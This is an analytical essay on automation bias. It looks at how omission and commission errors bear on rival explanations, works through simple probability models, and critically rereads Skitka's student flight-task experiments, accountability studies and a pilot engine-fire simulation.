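# Omission and commission errors as evidence about the causes of automation bias

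## The two errors and what each explanation predicts

Automation bias is people's tendency to rely on an automated aid's output instead of examining the evidence themselves. The aid can be a cockpit warning system, software that marks suspicious spots on an X-ray, an alert in a prescribing program, a car's navigation system, or a language model consulted for advice. These aids are right most of the time, and people often perform better with them than without. The bias shows when the aid is wrong and the person could find that out but goes along with it anyway.

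Researchers divide the resulting mistakes into omission and commission errors. An omission error is a failure to respond to a real event because the aid did not flag it. For example, a driver misses an exit because the navigation aid gives no instruction, even though the overhead sign names the right town in large letters. A commission error is acting on the aid's wrong alert, directive, mark or diagnosis although other available information contradicts it. For example, a driver follows the aid's instruction to turn left into a one-way street, despite a no-entry sign.

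A silent failure is an event that the aid should have flagged but did not. A wrong prompt is any false alert, directive, mark or diagnosis from the aid. Raw data are the gauges, images or records that a person can check the aid's output against, like the road signs in the example. Verification means looking up the raw data needed to confirm or refute the aid's output before acting.

Neither definition settles why the driver went wrong. The psychologist Linda Skitka, in *Automation*, a final report to NASA's Ames Research Center, counts a commission error both when people follow a directive without verifying it and when they follow it despite contrary indications. A driver who never saw the no-entry sign and a driver who saw it but believed the aid have made the same error for different reasons. The word "because" in the definition of an omission error leaves a similar question open. People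 also miss exits without a navigation aid, so blaming the aid for a missed exit requires knowing how often the driver would have missed it alone.

The two errors correspond to two ways of depending on a warning system, which the human-factors researcher Meyer distinguished in 2004. Compliance means acting because the aid has given a prompt, and reliance means taking no action because it has given none. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support*, attribute commission errors to undue compliance and omission errors to undue reliance. Neither habit is a fault in itself, since someone who complies with a correct fire alarm is using it as intended.

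The two errors are useful as evidence because a silent failure and a wrong prompt put different demands on a person. When the automation fails silently, the person has no hint of when or where to look and has to find the event unprompted, often in the middle of other work. A wrong prompt names the matter in question and so points the person to the gauge that would refute it. Rival explanations of automation bias make different predictions about how people will perform with and without such a cue.

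### The rival explanations

The simplest explanation is that people look at the raw data too little. This is half of the attentional account; the other half is that they look at the data without processing them. Someone who has to steer, follow a map and watch four gauges can look at only one thing at a time. Once an aid monitors the gauges, checking them seems like wasted effort. The person then misses a failure that the aid doesn't report (an omission error) or follows a wrong prompt without checking it against the gauges (a commission error). Both errors should increase with workload, and anything that draws people's eyes back to the raw data at the right moment should reduce both.

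Slides that the National Academies published in 2021 attribute both errors to reduced attention to a process as automation takes over more of it. People then fail to notice when the automation breaks down, and they follow its directions without looking at the underlying data. The slides use "automation bias" only for following bad advice and call the missed breakdown "complacency". Usage varies across the field; here automation bias covers both errors, and complacency means checking an automated function less than its reliability warrants. Parasuraman and Manzey reached a similar view in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), which reviewed the largely separate research on complacency and automation bias. They gave attention the central role in both, and reported that complacency appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention.

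The other half of the attentional account concerns people who look but don't take in what they see. A driver's eyes can rest on a no-entry sign for half a second while the driver thinks about parking. If this explanation is right, both errors should persist among people who demonstrably looked at the relevant gauge, and those people should be unable to report afterwards what it showed. A rule that makes people look should do little to reduce the errors. These predictions are hard to test because eye-trackers record only where the eyes point. Mumaw and Billman, in *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness*, caution against using such recordings as the sole measure. Someone who fixates on the gauge may or may not have read it. The absence of any fixation is stronger evidence that they didn't, at least if the gauge is too small to read from the corner of the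 eye.

On the discounting account, by contrast, people register the contradicting data but give the aid more weight. The usual explanation is that they treat the aid as an authority because it was expensive, experts built it, it has been right many times, and it has information the operator lacks. They follow a wrong prompt despite seeing the gauge that refutes it, and can describe the conflict afterwards. They should make this error more often the more authority they give the aid, and so less often when they believe the same prompt comes from a prototype. Requiring verification should change little, since they have already checked the data.

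Authority can contribute to errors even when an aid is silent and has given no instruction to obey, because a user who respects the aid may assume it would have flagged any problem. Alberdi and colleagues describe how this can happen in breast screening, where software marks areas of a mammogram that the reader may have overlooked. The designers meant the marks only as pointers, and the procedure forbade readers to drop a decision to recall a patient because the software had marked nothing. A reader who does so anyway has seen a feature and judged it suspicious, but then let the missing mark outweigh that judgement. If the patient has cancer, the result is an omission error, even though the reader did not overlook the feature.

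Anchoring is another possible explanation for the same overweighting. A person who anchors starts from the aid's answer and adjusts too little away from it, even without any particular respect for the aid. The effect depends on the order of events, so it should weaken if the person commits to a judgement before seeing the aid's answer. A wrong prompt provides a much stronger anchor than the absence of a prompt, unless the aid displays an explicit "all systems normal". Anchoring therefore predicts more commission errors than omission errors from an aid that gives prompts only when it detects something. It also partly overlaps with the attentional account, since a person who starts from the aid's diagnosis may look only for data that fit it and never check a gauge that contradicts it.

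Another explanation is motivational. People exert less effort in groups than alone, which psychologists call social loafing, and an aid may act as another member of the crew. The operator hands over responsibility to it and makes less effort. This explanation predicts both errors, and it predicts that both should fall when someone holds the operator accountable for the outcome. In one of Skitka's experiments, 39 students who had worked with an automated monitor filled in a questionnaire about it. Agreement that the aid had let them off-load responsibility correlated with omission errors at 0.44 and with commission errors at 0.66. These correlations fit the explanation, but the students answered after the task, and a student who has just followed the aid for an hour may well describe it as having been in charge. The motivational explanation is also compatible with the attentional one, since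 handing over responsibility could cause an operator to look less.

These explanations assume that the person relies on the aid in some way, but Alberdi and colleagues show that people can miss targets without relying on it. A sensitive aid usually produces many false marks. Examining and dismissing them leaves less time to search for targets the aid failed to mark. Operators under that pressure can miss targets even when they thoroughly distrust the aid. They can even overlook a target that the aid marked correctly, if the mark is in a cluster of obviously false ones.

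### Why the simple pairing fails

One possible explanation is that inattention causes omission errors, since missing something looks like a lapse of attention, and that authority causes commission errors, since obeying something looks like deference. Skitka treated the first claim as established and the second as open. If people follow wrong directives because they never consult the gauges (a "short-circuited analysis"), then both errors are at root problems of vigilance. If people consult the gauges but discount them, then commission errors have a separate psychological cause.

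The scheme is too quick because a person who never checks a wrong prompt also commits a commission error, and does so without any special regard for the aid. To avoid the error, a person has to get through three steps. Let v be the chance of checking the raw data after a wrong prompt, n the chance of noticing the contradiction once the person has checked, and r the chance of giving the contradiction its due weight once the person has noticed it. If a failure at any step means following the prompt, then

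P(commission) = 1 − v·n·r

The numbers in this example are invented. One operator seldom checks, but reads carefully and reasons well after checking (v = 0.4, n = 0.9, r = 0.95). Another nearly always checks and usually sees the conflict, but often sides with the aid (v = 0.95, n = 0.9, r = 0.4). The product is 0.342 for both, so each follows 66% of wrong prompts, and an experimenter who counts only commission errors cannot tell them apart.

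Interventions can distinguish these operators. If the software blocks any response until the operator has opened the relevant gauge (v = 1), the operator who seldom checked now errs on about 15% of wrong prompts, while the one who discounts the raw data still errs on 64%. The table adds an operator who looks at the gauge without taking in the reading. It also adds two more idealised remedies: a display so clear that nobody who looks can miss the conflict (n = 1), and a change in the aid's standing that makes people give the raw data full weight (r = 1).

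| Operator (illustration) | v | n | r | Wrong prompts followed | With v = 1 | With n = 1 | With r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seldom checks | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 66% | 15% | 62% | 64% |
| Looks without processing | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 66% | 64% | 15% | 62% |
| Discounts what the gauges show | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 66% | 64% | 62% | 15% |

Each remedy works on one operator and has little effect on the others. Under forced checking, the operator who looks without processing and the one who discounts give the same result, 64%. An experimenter who forces people to look and finds that they still follow wrong prompts therefore can't conclude from this alone that they defer to the aid. To distinguish the two operators, the experimenter needs evidence of what the person took in, such as their answer to a question about the gauge reading.

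An intervention can raise v while lowering n. If the software makes people open a gauge, they may just glance at it and move on. The formula also assumes that anyone who fails at one of the steps obeys the prompt, but some people will ignore it because they are busy, slow or generally suspicious of the device. Multiplying the whole expression by the probability that a person acts on an unrefuted prompt corrects for this. Finally, a group average of 66% may not describe anyone in the group. It could come from two thirds of the participants following every wrong prompt and a third following none.

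Omission errors have a matching formula. Let s be the chance that the person looks at the right raw data, unprompted, while the event is visible; d the chance of detecting the event on looking; and a the chance of acting on it despite the aid's silence. Then

P(omission) = 1 − s·d·a

Each term corresponds to one of those for commission errors, but unlike v, s depends on timing. In Skitka's flight task, a gauge that had gone into its red zone returned to normal after ten seconds if the participant did nothing. Someone who glanced at the gauge every 25 seconds would have a 10 in 25 chance of looking while it was in the red zone, so s = 0.4. With d = 0.9 and a = 0.95, that person would miss 66% of silent failures. Glancing every ten seconds would reduce this to about 15%.

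Alberdi and colleagues propose three main routes by which an aid can increase omissions, and these affect different terms. Reduced search, where the operator does not finish examining the raw data, lowers s. Misuse of the marks as a diagnosis, as with the reader who drops a recall, lowers a. A raised threshold, where the operator comes to require stronger signs before acting without a prompt, also lowers a. For example, a reader working alone might recall a patient because of a moderately suspicious feature. With the software available, the same reader waits to see whether a mark appears, and does not recall the patient if none does.

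A remedy aimed at one term can therefore leave the error unchanged. Alberdi and colleagues consider requiring users to record a provisional decision before they see the aid's marks. This rule ought to restore the search, and it is also the standard remedy for anchoring. It will help less than expected if the extra step takes time the user would have spent searching, or if a raised threshold caused the omissions.

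### What a dissociation can show

A manipulation that changes one type of error but not the other produces a single dissociation. A double dissociation needs two manipulations, one that changes only omission errors and another that changes only commission errors. Experimental psychologists value dissociations because two outcomes with the same cause should, roughly speaking, change together.

Single dissociations are weak evidence. Skitka reports one from a study in which students flew a simulated task, alone or in pairs, with an aid that failed to prompt them six times and prompted them wrongly six times. One group had been told only that they could verify the aid's directives, and another that they must. A third had received an explanation of both errors and how to avoid them, including advice to monitor the system when the aid was silent. The third group averaged 2.59 commission errors,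 against 3.84 in the group told only that they could verify. The training made no significant difference to omission errors, which averaged 1.85.

One reading is that the two errors have different causes and the training reached only one of them. At least two other readings don't require different causes. First, about half the participants made no omission errors to begin with, so the omission count had less room to fall. Second, a trained person can apply the lesson about wrong prompts whenever a prompt appears, but has no such cue when a failure is silent. In the formulas, training can therefore raise v without changing s. Commission errors would then drop while omission errors stayed the same, even if inattention were the only cause of both.

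A double dissociation, in which each error count can change while the other stays the same, rules out the concern that one count had no room to improve. It does not establish two kinds of mechanism, because people can hold separate expectations about whether an aid will catch events and whether its alerts will be correct. For example, a household whose smoke alarm goes off over toast may ignore the alarm when it sounds but still trust it to detect a real fire.

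Suppose an aid monitors 2,000 occasions, 100 of which contain a real event. It flags 95 of the events and misses 5, and it raises 380 false alerts on the other 1,900 occasions. A real event is then present in 95 of the 475 alerts (20%), but in only 5 of the 1,525 occasions when the aid is silent (about 0.3%). An observant user will check every alert and won't check when the aid is silent.

Halving the false alerts raises the chance that an alert is genuine from 20% to 33%, while the chance that silence conceals an event stays at about 0.3%. The user has reason to check alerts less and no reason to treat silence differently, so commission errors should become more likely per wrong prompt and omission errors should not change. If the original aid instead misses 25 events rather than 5, silence conceals an event 1.6% of the time, five times as often as before, while the chance that an alert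 is genuine falls only from 20% to about 16%. The user now has reason to check more during silence, so omission errors should become less likely per missed event and commission errors should barely change. This double dissociation comes from a single process, in which the user learns how often each output of the aid is right and checks accordingly.

Alberdi and colleagues call a version of this "normative reliance" because it is consistent with rational decision-making. When many of an aid's marks are spurious, users correctly learn that an unmarked area is probably clean, and search it less. They will then miss the target on the rare occasion when the aid misses it. A dissociation between the errors is thus good evidence that people treat prompts and the absence of prompts separately. To show that people also process them by different mechanisms, an experimenter has to hold expectations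 constant or measure what people looked at, what they noticed, and how they interpreted it.

Positive correlations call for the same care. If people who make many omission errors also make many commission errors, the two may share a cause, but a careless participant will do badly on both for many reasons.

### Confounds in comparing the errors

Most experiments report a count of each error, and readers naturally compare the counts. Several things can make the comparison misleading.

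The aid's two failures may differ in how often they occur or how much harm they do. A person who has met thirty false alerts and only one failure to alert has had more chances to learn that alerts can be wrong than that silence can, and this alone may explain a difference in the error rates. Unequal consequences can also produce a difference. A missed cancer is worse than a needless recall, but a screening programme can handle only so many recalls, and readers who know this will consider both when they set their thresholds. Sometimes an institution has already decided how to weigh the consequences. Pilots have strict instructions to treat every message from the traffic collision avoidance system, which warns of other aircraft nearby, as genuine and urgent. A pilot who follows a false message has obeyed the procedure, so it would be odd to attribute the error to bias.

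Commission errors also lack an unaided baseline. For omission errors, an experimenter can remove the aid, present the same events, and count how many people miss them; the difference is the part of the omission rate that the aid is responsible for. Commission errors don't allow this comparison when they consist of following a wrong directive from the aid, because without the aid there is no directive to follow. Skitka makes this point about the flight task, where only the group with the aid could make commission errors. Some other settings allow a partial comparison. Radiologists without software also recall healthy patients, so researchers can test whether false marks add to the false recalls. Where no such comparison exists, a high commission rate shows that people follow wrong prompts, but not how much this depends on the source being a machine, since they might follow a colleague's wrong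 instruction just as often.

A general preference for acting can also look like deference to the aid. In most experiments, the aid's prompts call for doing something, while the contradicting gauges imply doing nothing. People who prefer to act when unsure will then follow wrong prompts whatever they think of the aid. Skitka later varied whether the computer or the gauges called for action, to separate the two explanations. By itself, a preference for acting should raise commission errors and, if anything, lower omission errors, because the same people will respond more quickly to a doubtful gauge. It is therefore a poor explanation for why some people make many errors of both kinds.

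Scoring rules alone can create a difference between the two errors. In Skitka's task, an omission error meant no response at all, and any button press, even the wrong one, counted as awareness of the event. A commission error meant a response that matched the aid's directive. The omission score therefore tended to measure whether people had noticed something, and the commission score whether they agreed with the aid. However, a participant who saw the needle in the red but waited for the aid to confirm it was also scored as having missed the event.

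### When a missed failure is no fault

Much of this literature describes people who miss silent failures as complacent. Moray and Inagaki objected to the word in 2000. Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article by an aviation consultancy, reproduces their complaint that calling operators complacent blames them for missing signals when the fault may lie in the design of the system. The complaint rests on the fact that an operator cannot watch several displays continuously, so the best available sampling plan gives few glances to a display on which trouble is rare. Even an operator who follows that plan perfectly will miss some rare failures, so a missed failure cannot, on its own, show that the operator was looking too little.

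A small calculation makes the point concrete. Let each glance cost c in time and attention taken from other work. Failures arrive at a rate λ, each stays visible for a time D, and each missed one costs C. An operator who glances once every T, with T no shorter than D, catches a share D/T of the failures. The cost per unit of time is

c/T + λC(1 − D/T) = λC + (c − λCD)/T

If c is larger than λCD, the total falls as glances become rarer, and the best plan is never to look. If c is smaller, the best plan is to glance once every D and catch every failure. With one failure an hour, visible for ten seconds, catching it for certain takes 360 glances an hour, so looking is worthwhile only if a missed failure is more than 360 times as bad as a glance. If the aid fails only once in ten hours, the figure rises to 3,600. A student in a laboratory, who loses little by missing a gauge reading and has a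 demanding tracking task to keep up, may be right not to look.

Real operators do not solve such equations, and they may misjudge the terms. The engineer Innes-Jones, in a 2012 conference paper summarised by Aerossurance, describes an operator who weighs the lower workload of monitoring less against the perceived risk that the automation will fail. Innes-Jones would drop the word "complacency" and ask instead whether people perceived the risk correctly and how much of it they were prepared to accept. These questions are more useful to an accident investigator than whether the crew were complacent. They also avoid the circular reasoning that investigations easily fall into, where the only evidence of complacency is the missed signal that complacency is supposed to explain.

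Breaking the circle requires a norm for how much checking the situation warranted, worked out independently of whether the operator caught the failure. Bagheri and Jamieson, in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, derived one for a simulated flight task with one automated component by attaching costs to the ways participants could divide their attention. The best strategy in their model was the same however reliable the automation was. This goes against the intuition that a more reliable aid always deserves less watching. The small calculation above gives a similar result, since the best interval is D whatever the failure rate, provided that checking is worthwhile at all.

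Bagheri and Jamieson then applied the model to data from earlier experiments. Participants whose automation had constant, high reliability monitored in a more costly way than the others, which seems to support the charge of complacency. But their monitoring became more efficient as the sessions went on. Growing complacency should make monitoring worse over time, so Bagheri and Jamieson concluded that it did not explain the poor overall performance. Any such conclusion depends on the costs researchers assign. A norm is easier to set when the task dictates which readings a person needs before accepting a diagnosis, as in the simulated life-support system that later researchers used to count the checks operators skipped.

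## Students in a simulated flight task

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier of San Francisco State University and Mark Burdick of NASA's Ames Research Center ran the flight task with students at the University of Illinois at Chicago. The software, W/PANES, came from Ames and simulates the steering and monitoring in an airliner cockpit. Students could use it after some instruction and two five-minute practice runs.

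The screen had four parts. At the top right, a target circle drifted, and the student used a joystick to keep it lined up with a symbol for the aircraft. This tracking task never paused and demanded more steady attention than anything else on the screen. At the bottom right, a pink square travelled across a map past waypoints marked by red and blue triangles, and the student pressed a red or blue button as it passed each one. The gauges were at the bottom left. When one needle entered a red zone, the student had to press that gauge's button, and when three were in the red together, the student had to press a reset button. The top left showed messages from the automated monitoring aid, which announced events and recommended what to press.

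In the first experiment, 80 undergraduates each flew eight trials of just over eight minutes, 40 of them with the aid and 40 without. The session contained 100 events. The aid announced 88 of them correctly, stayed silent on six, and gave a wrong prompt on the other six. Skitka told the students with the aid that it could miss events and give faulty information, but that every other instrument was always accurate. A real pilot might suspect the gauge when it disagreed with the aid, but these students had been given no reason to. All 40 students with the aid recalled afterwards that the gauges were accurate. Three described the aid as completely reliable, but they still put its failure rate above zero when Skitka asked for a figure.

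### With and without the aid

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 of the same six (3%). So almost all the misses came from having the aid, not from the difficulty of the task.

Skitka's discussion of the result puts the aided students' accuracy on these six events at 65%, but the mean of 2.44 misses out of six implies 59%. The mean is more trustworthy, because correct responses across the session add up to exactly the reported total only if the aided students missed 2.44. The 65% probably came from the other type of error, since students followed 3.92 of six wrong prompts, which is 65%. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), which covered the published version of the experiment, correctly gives the error rates as 41% for omissions and 65% for wrong prompts.

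A fairly small change in how often students looked at the gauges, rather than a collapse of vigilance, could raise the share of missed events from 3% to 41%. If all six events were gauges that stayed red for ten seconds, and anyone who looked responded, a student who checked the gauges every ten seconds would catch everything, while one who checked every 17 seconds would miss 41%.

The students with the aid also had some reason to look less. Without it, gauges could be in the red for up to a fifth of the session (78 gauge events of up to ten seconds each, in about 4,000 seconds), so a student who glanced at them often found something to do. With the aid, only four gauge events went unannounced, lasting at most 40 seconds in total, or 1% of the session. The experiment shows that people with an aid monitor less well than people without one. But we can't tell from the omission rate whether they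 monitored less than they should have, which is the separate question Moray and Inagaki raised.

It isn't clear where the spare attention went. The attentional account suggests it should go to the competing task, but the students with the aid did not track significantly better. They also rated the session equally difficult and reported the same effort. Reading a message every 43 seconds or so may have used up some of the attention the aid saved.

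The aid helped over the session as a whole. On the 88 events it announced correctly, students with the aid averaged 83.03 correct responses and students without it averaged 71.85, a gain of about 11. Students with the aid lost about two correct responses when it failed to announce an event and about four when it gave a wrong prompt, which left them about five ahead. Much of the gain may have come from being told which button to press rather than that something had happened. Students without the aid missed 3% of the six critical events but made mistakes on 18% of the ordinary ones. Any button press counted as noticing a critical event, while an ordinary event required the right button. If these students noticed both kinds of event equally well, most of their mistakes on ordinary events were wrong presses.

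Students followed an average of 3.92 wrong prompts. This figure has no unaided baseline, for the reason given earlier, but it is still hard to reconcile with a simple version of the attentional account. If students only had trouble knowing when to look, they should have done better with wrong prompts, which point to the gauge to check, than with silent failures, but they did worse. Either they followed the prompt without looking at the gauge, or they looked and sided with the aid. The first possibility doesn't require much trust in the aid. Of its 94 prompts, 88 were right, so a student who always followed them without checking would be right about 15 times in 16, and an occasional needless press has little consequence in a laboratory. Skitka calls following the gauges the rational response, which is true for anyone who has already read them, but reading them takes attention away from keeping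 a moving circle lined up.

The students differed widely in how often they followed the aid's wrong prompts. Of the 39 whose commission errors Skitka analysed, nine followed all six, nine followed five, and only one followed none. If everyone had had the same 65% chance of following each prompt, only about three would have followed all six. So some students were consistently more inclined to follow the aid than others.

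### What the error-prone students believed

Aviation Today summarised Skitka and colleagues' candidate explanations as mental short cuts, loafing, spreading responsibility, and the computer's standing as an authority. After the flights, the students with the aid answered questions relevant to some of these explanations. The table shows the correlation of each answer with each error, and an asterisk marks statistically significant correlations.

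| Answer after the task | Omission errors | Commission errors |
|---|---|---|
| The aid helped me respond more accurately | 0.44* | 0.59* |
| The aid let me off-load responsibility | 0.44* | 0.66* |
| I tried to improve on every trial | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| Estimated share of events the aid missed | −0.32 | −0.28 |
| Estimated share of wrong directives | −0.35* | −0.44* |

The last two rows show negative correlations between errors and students' estimates of how often the aid failed. Students who thought the aid failed more often made fewer errors, so those who thought it reliable made more. Skitka writes the opposite, that the students who thought the aid most reliable were the least likely to make errors, and calls the overall picture somewhat contradictory. If the table's signs are correct, the text has the relationship backwards and the contradiction disappears, because the students who believed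 the aid helped and those who thought it rarely failed both made more errors.

That still leaves open whether the doubt or the checking came first. Students who doubted the aid may have checked it more and so made fewer errors. Or students who checked more may have caught the aid failing more often and so raised their estimates of how often it failed. A student who follows a wrong prompt without looking at the gauge doesn't know to count it as a failure.

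As a group, the students underestimated the aid's reliability. Skitka put it at 94%, both for announcing events and for giving correct directives, while the students' average estimates were 81% and 82%. People can believe that an aid is wrong nearly a fifth of the time and still not check when it prompts them. Excessive confidence in the aid's accuracy therefore can't explain the average error rate, though differences in confidence may help explain who erred most.

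The table is more useful, though still limited, for judging whether the two errors share a cause. Every measure that correlates clearly with one error correlates in the same direction with the other. If students had separate expectations about the automation's silence and its prompts, their estimates of missed events should have correlated mainly with omission errors, and their estimates of wrong directives mainly with commission errors. There is little sign of this, since the two estimates correlate about equally with omission errors (−0.32 and −0.35). With only 39 students, the differences between neighbouring correlations are weak evidence.

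However, shared correlates are weaker evidence than they look. Skitka doesn't report the correlation between the two errors in this experiment. Given only that they correlate with off-loading at 0.44 and 0.66, their correlation with each other could be anywhere from roughly −0.4 to almost 1. It would be about 0.29 if off-loading were the only thing connecting them.

As the row on effort shows, students who reported trying harder made no fewer errors of either kind, which is evidence against the idea that error-prone students were simply slacking. But the questions were about tracking and speed of response, and a student who puts all their effort into those may be less likely to stop and check.

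### Making students accountable

If students err because they leave responsibility to the aid, making them accountable should reduce their errors. *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) reported an early version of this result. In a simulated cockpit, participants who saw themselves as accountable for their performance or accuracy were less prone to automation bias. But seeing oneself as accountable is partly a matter of temperament, and conscientious people might check more anyway, so assigning accountability is a stronger test.

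Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published such a test in 2000, with 181 participants. Students held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer omission and commission errors and verified the aid's output more often. *Check the box!*, a 2023 study of recruiters working with AI, cites this finding among the strategies for avoiding automation bias.

The rise in verification matters more than the fall in either error count. Commission errors could have fallen because students checked more or because they gave more weight to what they saw. Since verification also rose, at least part of the improvement probably came from checking (v in the formula for commission errors). *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) distinguishes "weak" automation bias, where people follow the aid without consulting evidence that contradicts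 it, from a "strong" form, where they know of the evidence and follow the aid anyway. Accountability seems to have reduced the weak form. It may have reduced the strong form too, but a count of checks can't show that.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick also asked whether the students believed that computers make better decisions than people. Jovchevski and colleagues report that students who believed this made more commission errors, but the relationship was fairly weak. Skitka and colleagues concluded that automation bias comes from limits on how people process information and not from a belief in the machine's authority. They had found a much stronger link in earlier work where all the relevant data were easy to get at, as in the written scenarios that Skitka used later. They explain the difference by saying that beliefs about authority matter most when checking the data takes no effort, and that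 once people have to work to find contradicting data, their willingness to do so matters more. If that is right, commission errors have different causes in different settings, and an experimenter can change the apparent cause by changing how hard the raw data are to reach.

Telling people they will be held accountable might reduce both errors even if the two had quite different causes, because accountability does several things at once. The reduction in both is therefore weaker evidence for a shared cause than it looks. Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, quotes the 2000 paper's definition of accountability as pressure to attend to more information and to combine it in more complicated ways. More attention would reduce omissions, and better combination would reduce the commission errors of people who had seen the conflict. Wilkins also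 reviews experiments from the 1980s in which the psychologist Philip Tetlock found that accountability reduced anchoring, because accountable people gave less weight to whatever information they received first.

Another objection is that accountability may have raised effort in general. Students who expect to justify the accuracy of each decision have a specific goal and a reason to pursue it, and people with specific goals tend to do better at most tasks. A cash prize for accuracy might then have worked just as well, and the result would be weak evidence about whether people pass responsibility to a machine. This objection weakens the motivational explanation more than the attentional one, which doesn't depend on why people look more. A general lack of effort also can't explain most of the problem. In the first experiment, students without the aid missed only 3% of the critical events while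 reporting no more effort than the others, so the errors that extra effort prevented mostly occurred only with the aid.

Students' performance on the tracking task would help to show whether accountability raised effort on every task or mainly moved attention to the gauges. Greater effort overall should improve tracking or at least keep it steady, while a shift of attention to the gauges should make it worse.

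Wilkins also points out that in these experiments the researcher was present and acted as an authority figure, so students may have been complying with that person more than thinking about their accountability. Wilkins had 40 people play a resource-sharing game with an automated partner, and told half that an interview would follow and the other half that nobody was collecting data. The groups differed in how much they shared and in their scores, even though no authority figure was there. But telling people that their data don't count is likely to make them stop trying, so the difference may come from the comparison group as much as from the accountable one. The accountable players also did not rate themselves significantly better prepared to justify their decisions.

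A later experiment, *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*, had 52 students identify friends and enemies in a simulated combat task. Students whose aid was right 60% of the time made more identification errors than those whose aid was right 80% of the time, except when they were held accountable. This fits the flight-task result and extends it to another kind of work. The experiment can't show whether omission and commission errors share a cause, because the reported measure combines all mistaken identifications.

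### Partners, training and the word "Verify"

Accountability affects a person's motives. Skitka and colleagues also tried changing the working arrangements, in an experiment with 144 students. Of these, 48 flew alone and the other 96 formed 48 two-person crews. The pilot did the tracking and pressed all the buttons. The co-pilot helped watch for events and also had 75 multiplication problems to do, as a stand-in for a real co-pilot's other duties. Both the solo students and the crews were divided among the three kinds of training described earlier (students could verify, had to verify, or learned about the two errors). Half the students saw the word "Verify" with every directive.

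Two people watching independently should miss far fewer failures than one. Across the experiment, students missed about 31% of silent failures, so two independent observers would both miss only about 10%. Skitka found no significant difference between pairs and individuals in omission or commission errors. With 48 pairs and 48 individuals, an improvement that large would have been hard to overlook.

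The pairs therefore did not work as two independent monitors, possibly because the co-pilots had arithmetic to do and had to tell the pilot about anything they noticed, which they had no time to do if the pilot obeyed a prompt at once. Social loafing may also have contributed. Skitka cites a 1989 experiment by Harkins and Szymanski in which people working in groups made more than twice as many errors at detecting brief flashes as people working alone. The second person affected neither type of error, which is equally compatible with a shared cause and with two separate causes that a busy co-pilot does nothing about.

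The word "Verify" made no significant difference either. This is unsurprising for omission errors, since the word appeared only with a directive and the aid gives no directive when it fails silently. The result for commission errors is more informative, because the word appeared beside the message that needed checking and students still followed wrong prompts as often. They may have stopped reading a word that appeared every time, or they may have glanced at the gauge and followed the aid anyway. The experiment recorded errors but not where students looked, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

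Telling students that they *must* verify had no clear effect, although they averaged slightly fewer commission errors (3.31) than students told only that they could (3.84). Together with the accountability study, this suggests that students already knew they were supposed to check, so the instruction added little, while having to answer for the result gave them a reason to do it. This evidence is only suggestive because the comparison is between two separate experiments.

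Published accounts conflict on the effect of training students about the errors themselves. In the NASA report, as described earlier, this training reduced commission errors but not omission errors. A 1998 conference abstract on the student and pilot crew experiments gives the opposite result, that training reduced the students' omission errors. The journal article, *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, 2000), agrees with the NASA report, which also gives the means. The 1998 abstract almost certainly used one word in place of the other by mistake.

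The effect of training is weaker than it appears in the NASA report. Skitka gives an F ratio, which compares the variation between groups with the variation within them, of 12.80. The means and standard deviations in the same report imply a value of only about 3.8, assuming 32 crews in each training group. The numerator of the ratio is close to 12.80, so someone may have copied the wrong column. A value of 3.8 is still statistically significant, but on these numbers only the contrast with ordinary instructions is well supported. Skitka also reports a significant difference between students who learned about the errors and those who simply had to verify, but that gap, 2.59 against 3.31, could be due to chance.

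Training could have reduced omission and commission errors by the same proportion, even though only the drop in commission errors was significant. Commission errors fell by about a third. An equal proportional cut would have lowered omission errors from their average of 1.85 to about 1.2, but with groups of this size and a standard deviation of 1.81, the experiment would have failed to detect such a drop more often than not.

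The other caveat, that about half the participants had no omission errors to reduce, rests on a doubtful figure. Skitka reports that 51% made at least one, but this can't be correct if the reported mean and standard deviation are. Even if the errors were spread as evenly as possible among 51% of the participants, the standard deviation would be larger than the one reported. The unaided students in the first experiment missed only 0.18 of six events on average, so a much lower count than 1.85 was possible on this task.

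If the dissociation is real, both accounts can explain it. On the attentional account, only a prompt gives students a cue to apply the lesson. On the discounting account, a lecture on how people over-rely on aids might make students trust the aid less and so change how they responded to conflicts they noticed. Skitka told Aviation Today that pointing out the possible errors during training was the most immediate step available. The benefit to students was modest, and in *Aircrews and automation bias*, Mosier (2001) found no effect of either the training or the prompts to verify among professional aircrews.

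## Airline pilots and the false engine-fire warning

The students may have followed wrong prompts because they barely knew the task after ten minutes' practice and had little to lose. Airline pilots read engine gauges for a living, yet they make the same kind of error. Early evidence comes from *Electronic Checklists* (Mosier, Palmer and Degani, 1992), in which crews handled a simulated engine emergency using either a traditional paper checklist or one of two electronic ones.

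Mosier's *Myths of Expert Decision Making and Automated Decision Aids* describes a two-engine airliner taking off from San Francisco after a report of birds near the end of the runway. As it climbs, the fire handle for the left engine lights up briefly and goes out. An "ENGINE FIRE" message appears, and an electronic checklist opens by itself at the steps for that engine, which include shutting it down. The gauges show the left engine weakening for a few moments and then recovering. They also show the right engine rapidly getting worse, but no message or checklist appears for it.

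Among crews whose checklist automatically sensed the aircraft's state, 75% shut down the left engine, compared with 25% of crews using a paper checklist. Shutting down the left engine was a mistake because it left the aircraft with only the more badly damaged engine.

This scenario mixes omission and commission errors. The message about the left engine was a wrong prompt, though less clearly wrong than those in the student task, since the engine had faltered. The right engine declined without an alert. A crew could shut down the left engine because they trusted the checklist or because they never noticed that the right engine was worse, and the shutdown rate does not distinguish between these causes.

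The crews with paper checklists provide the baseline for commission errors that the student task lacked. If all the crews saw the same fire light and message, the self-opening checklist caused the extra 50 percentage points. But simulator studies with professional crews tend to be small, so the difference between 75% and 25% could be due to chance. If the type of checklist had no effect, a gap at least that large would occur about 13% of the time with eight crews in each group and about 4% of the time with twelve.

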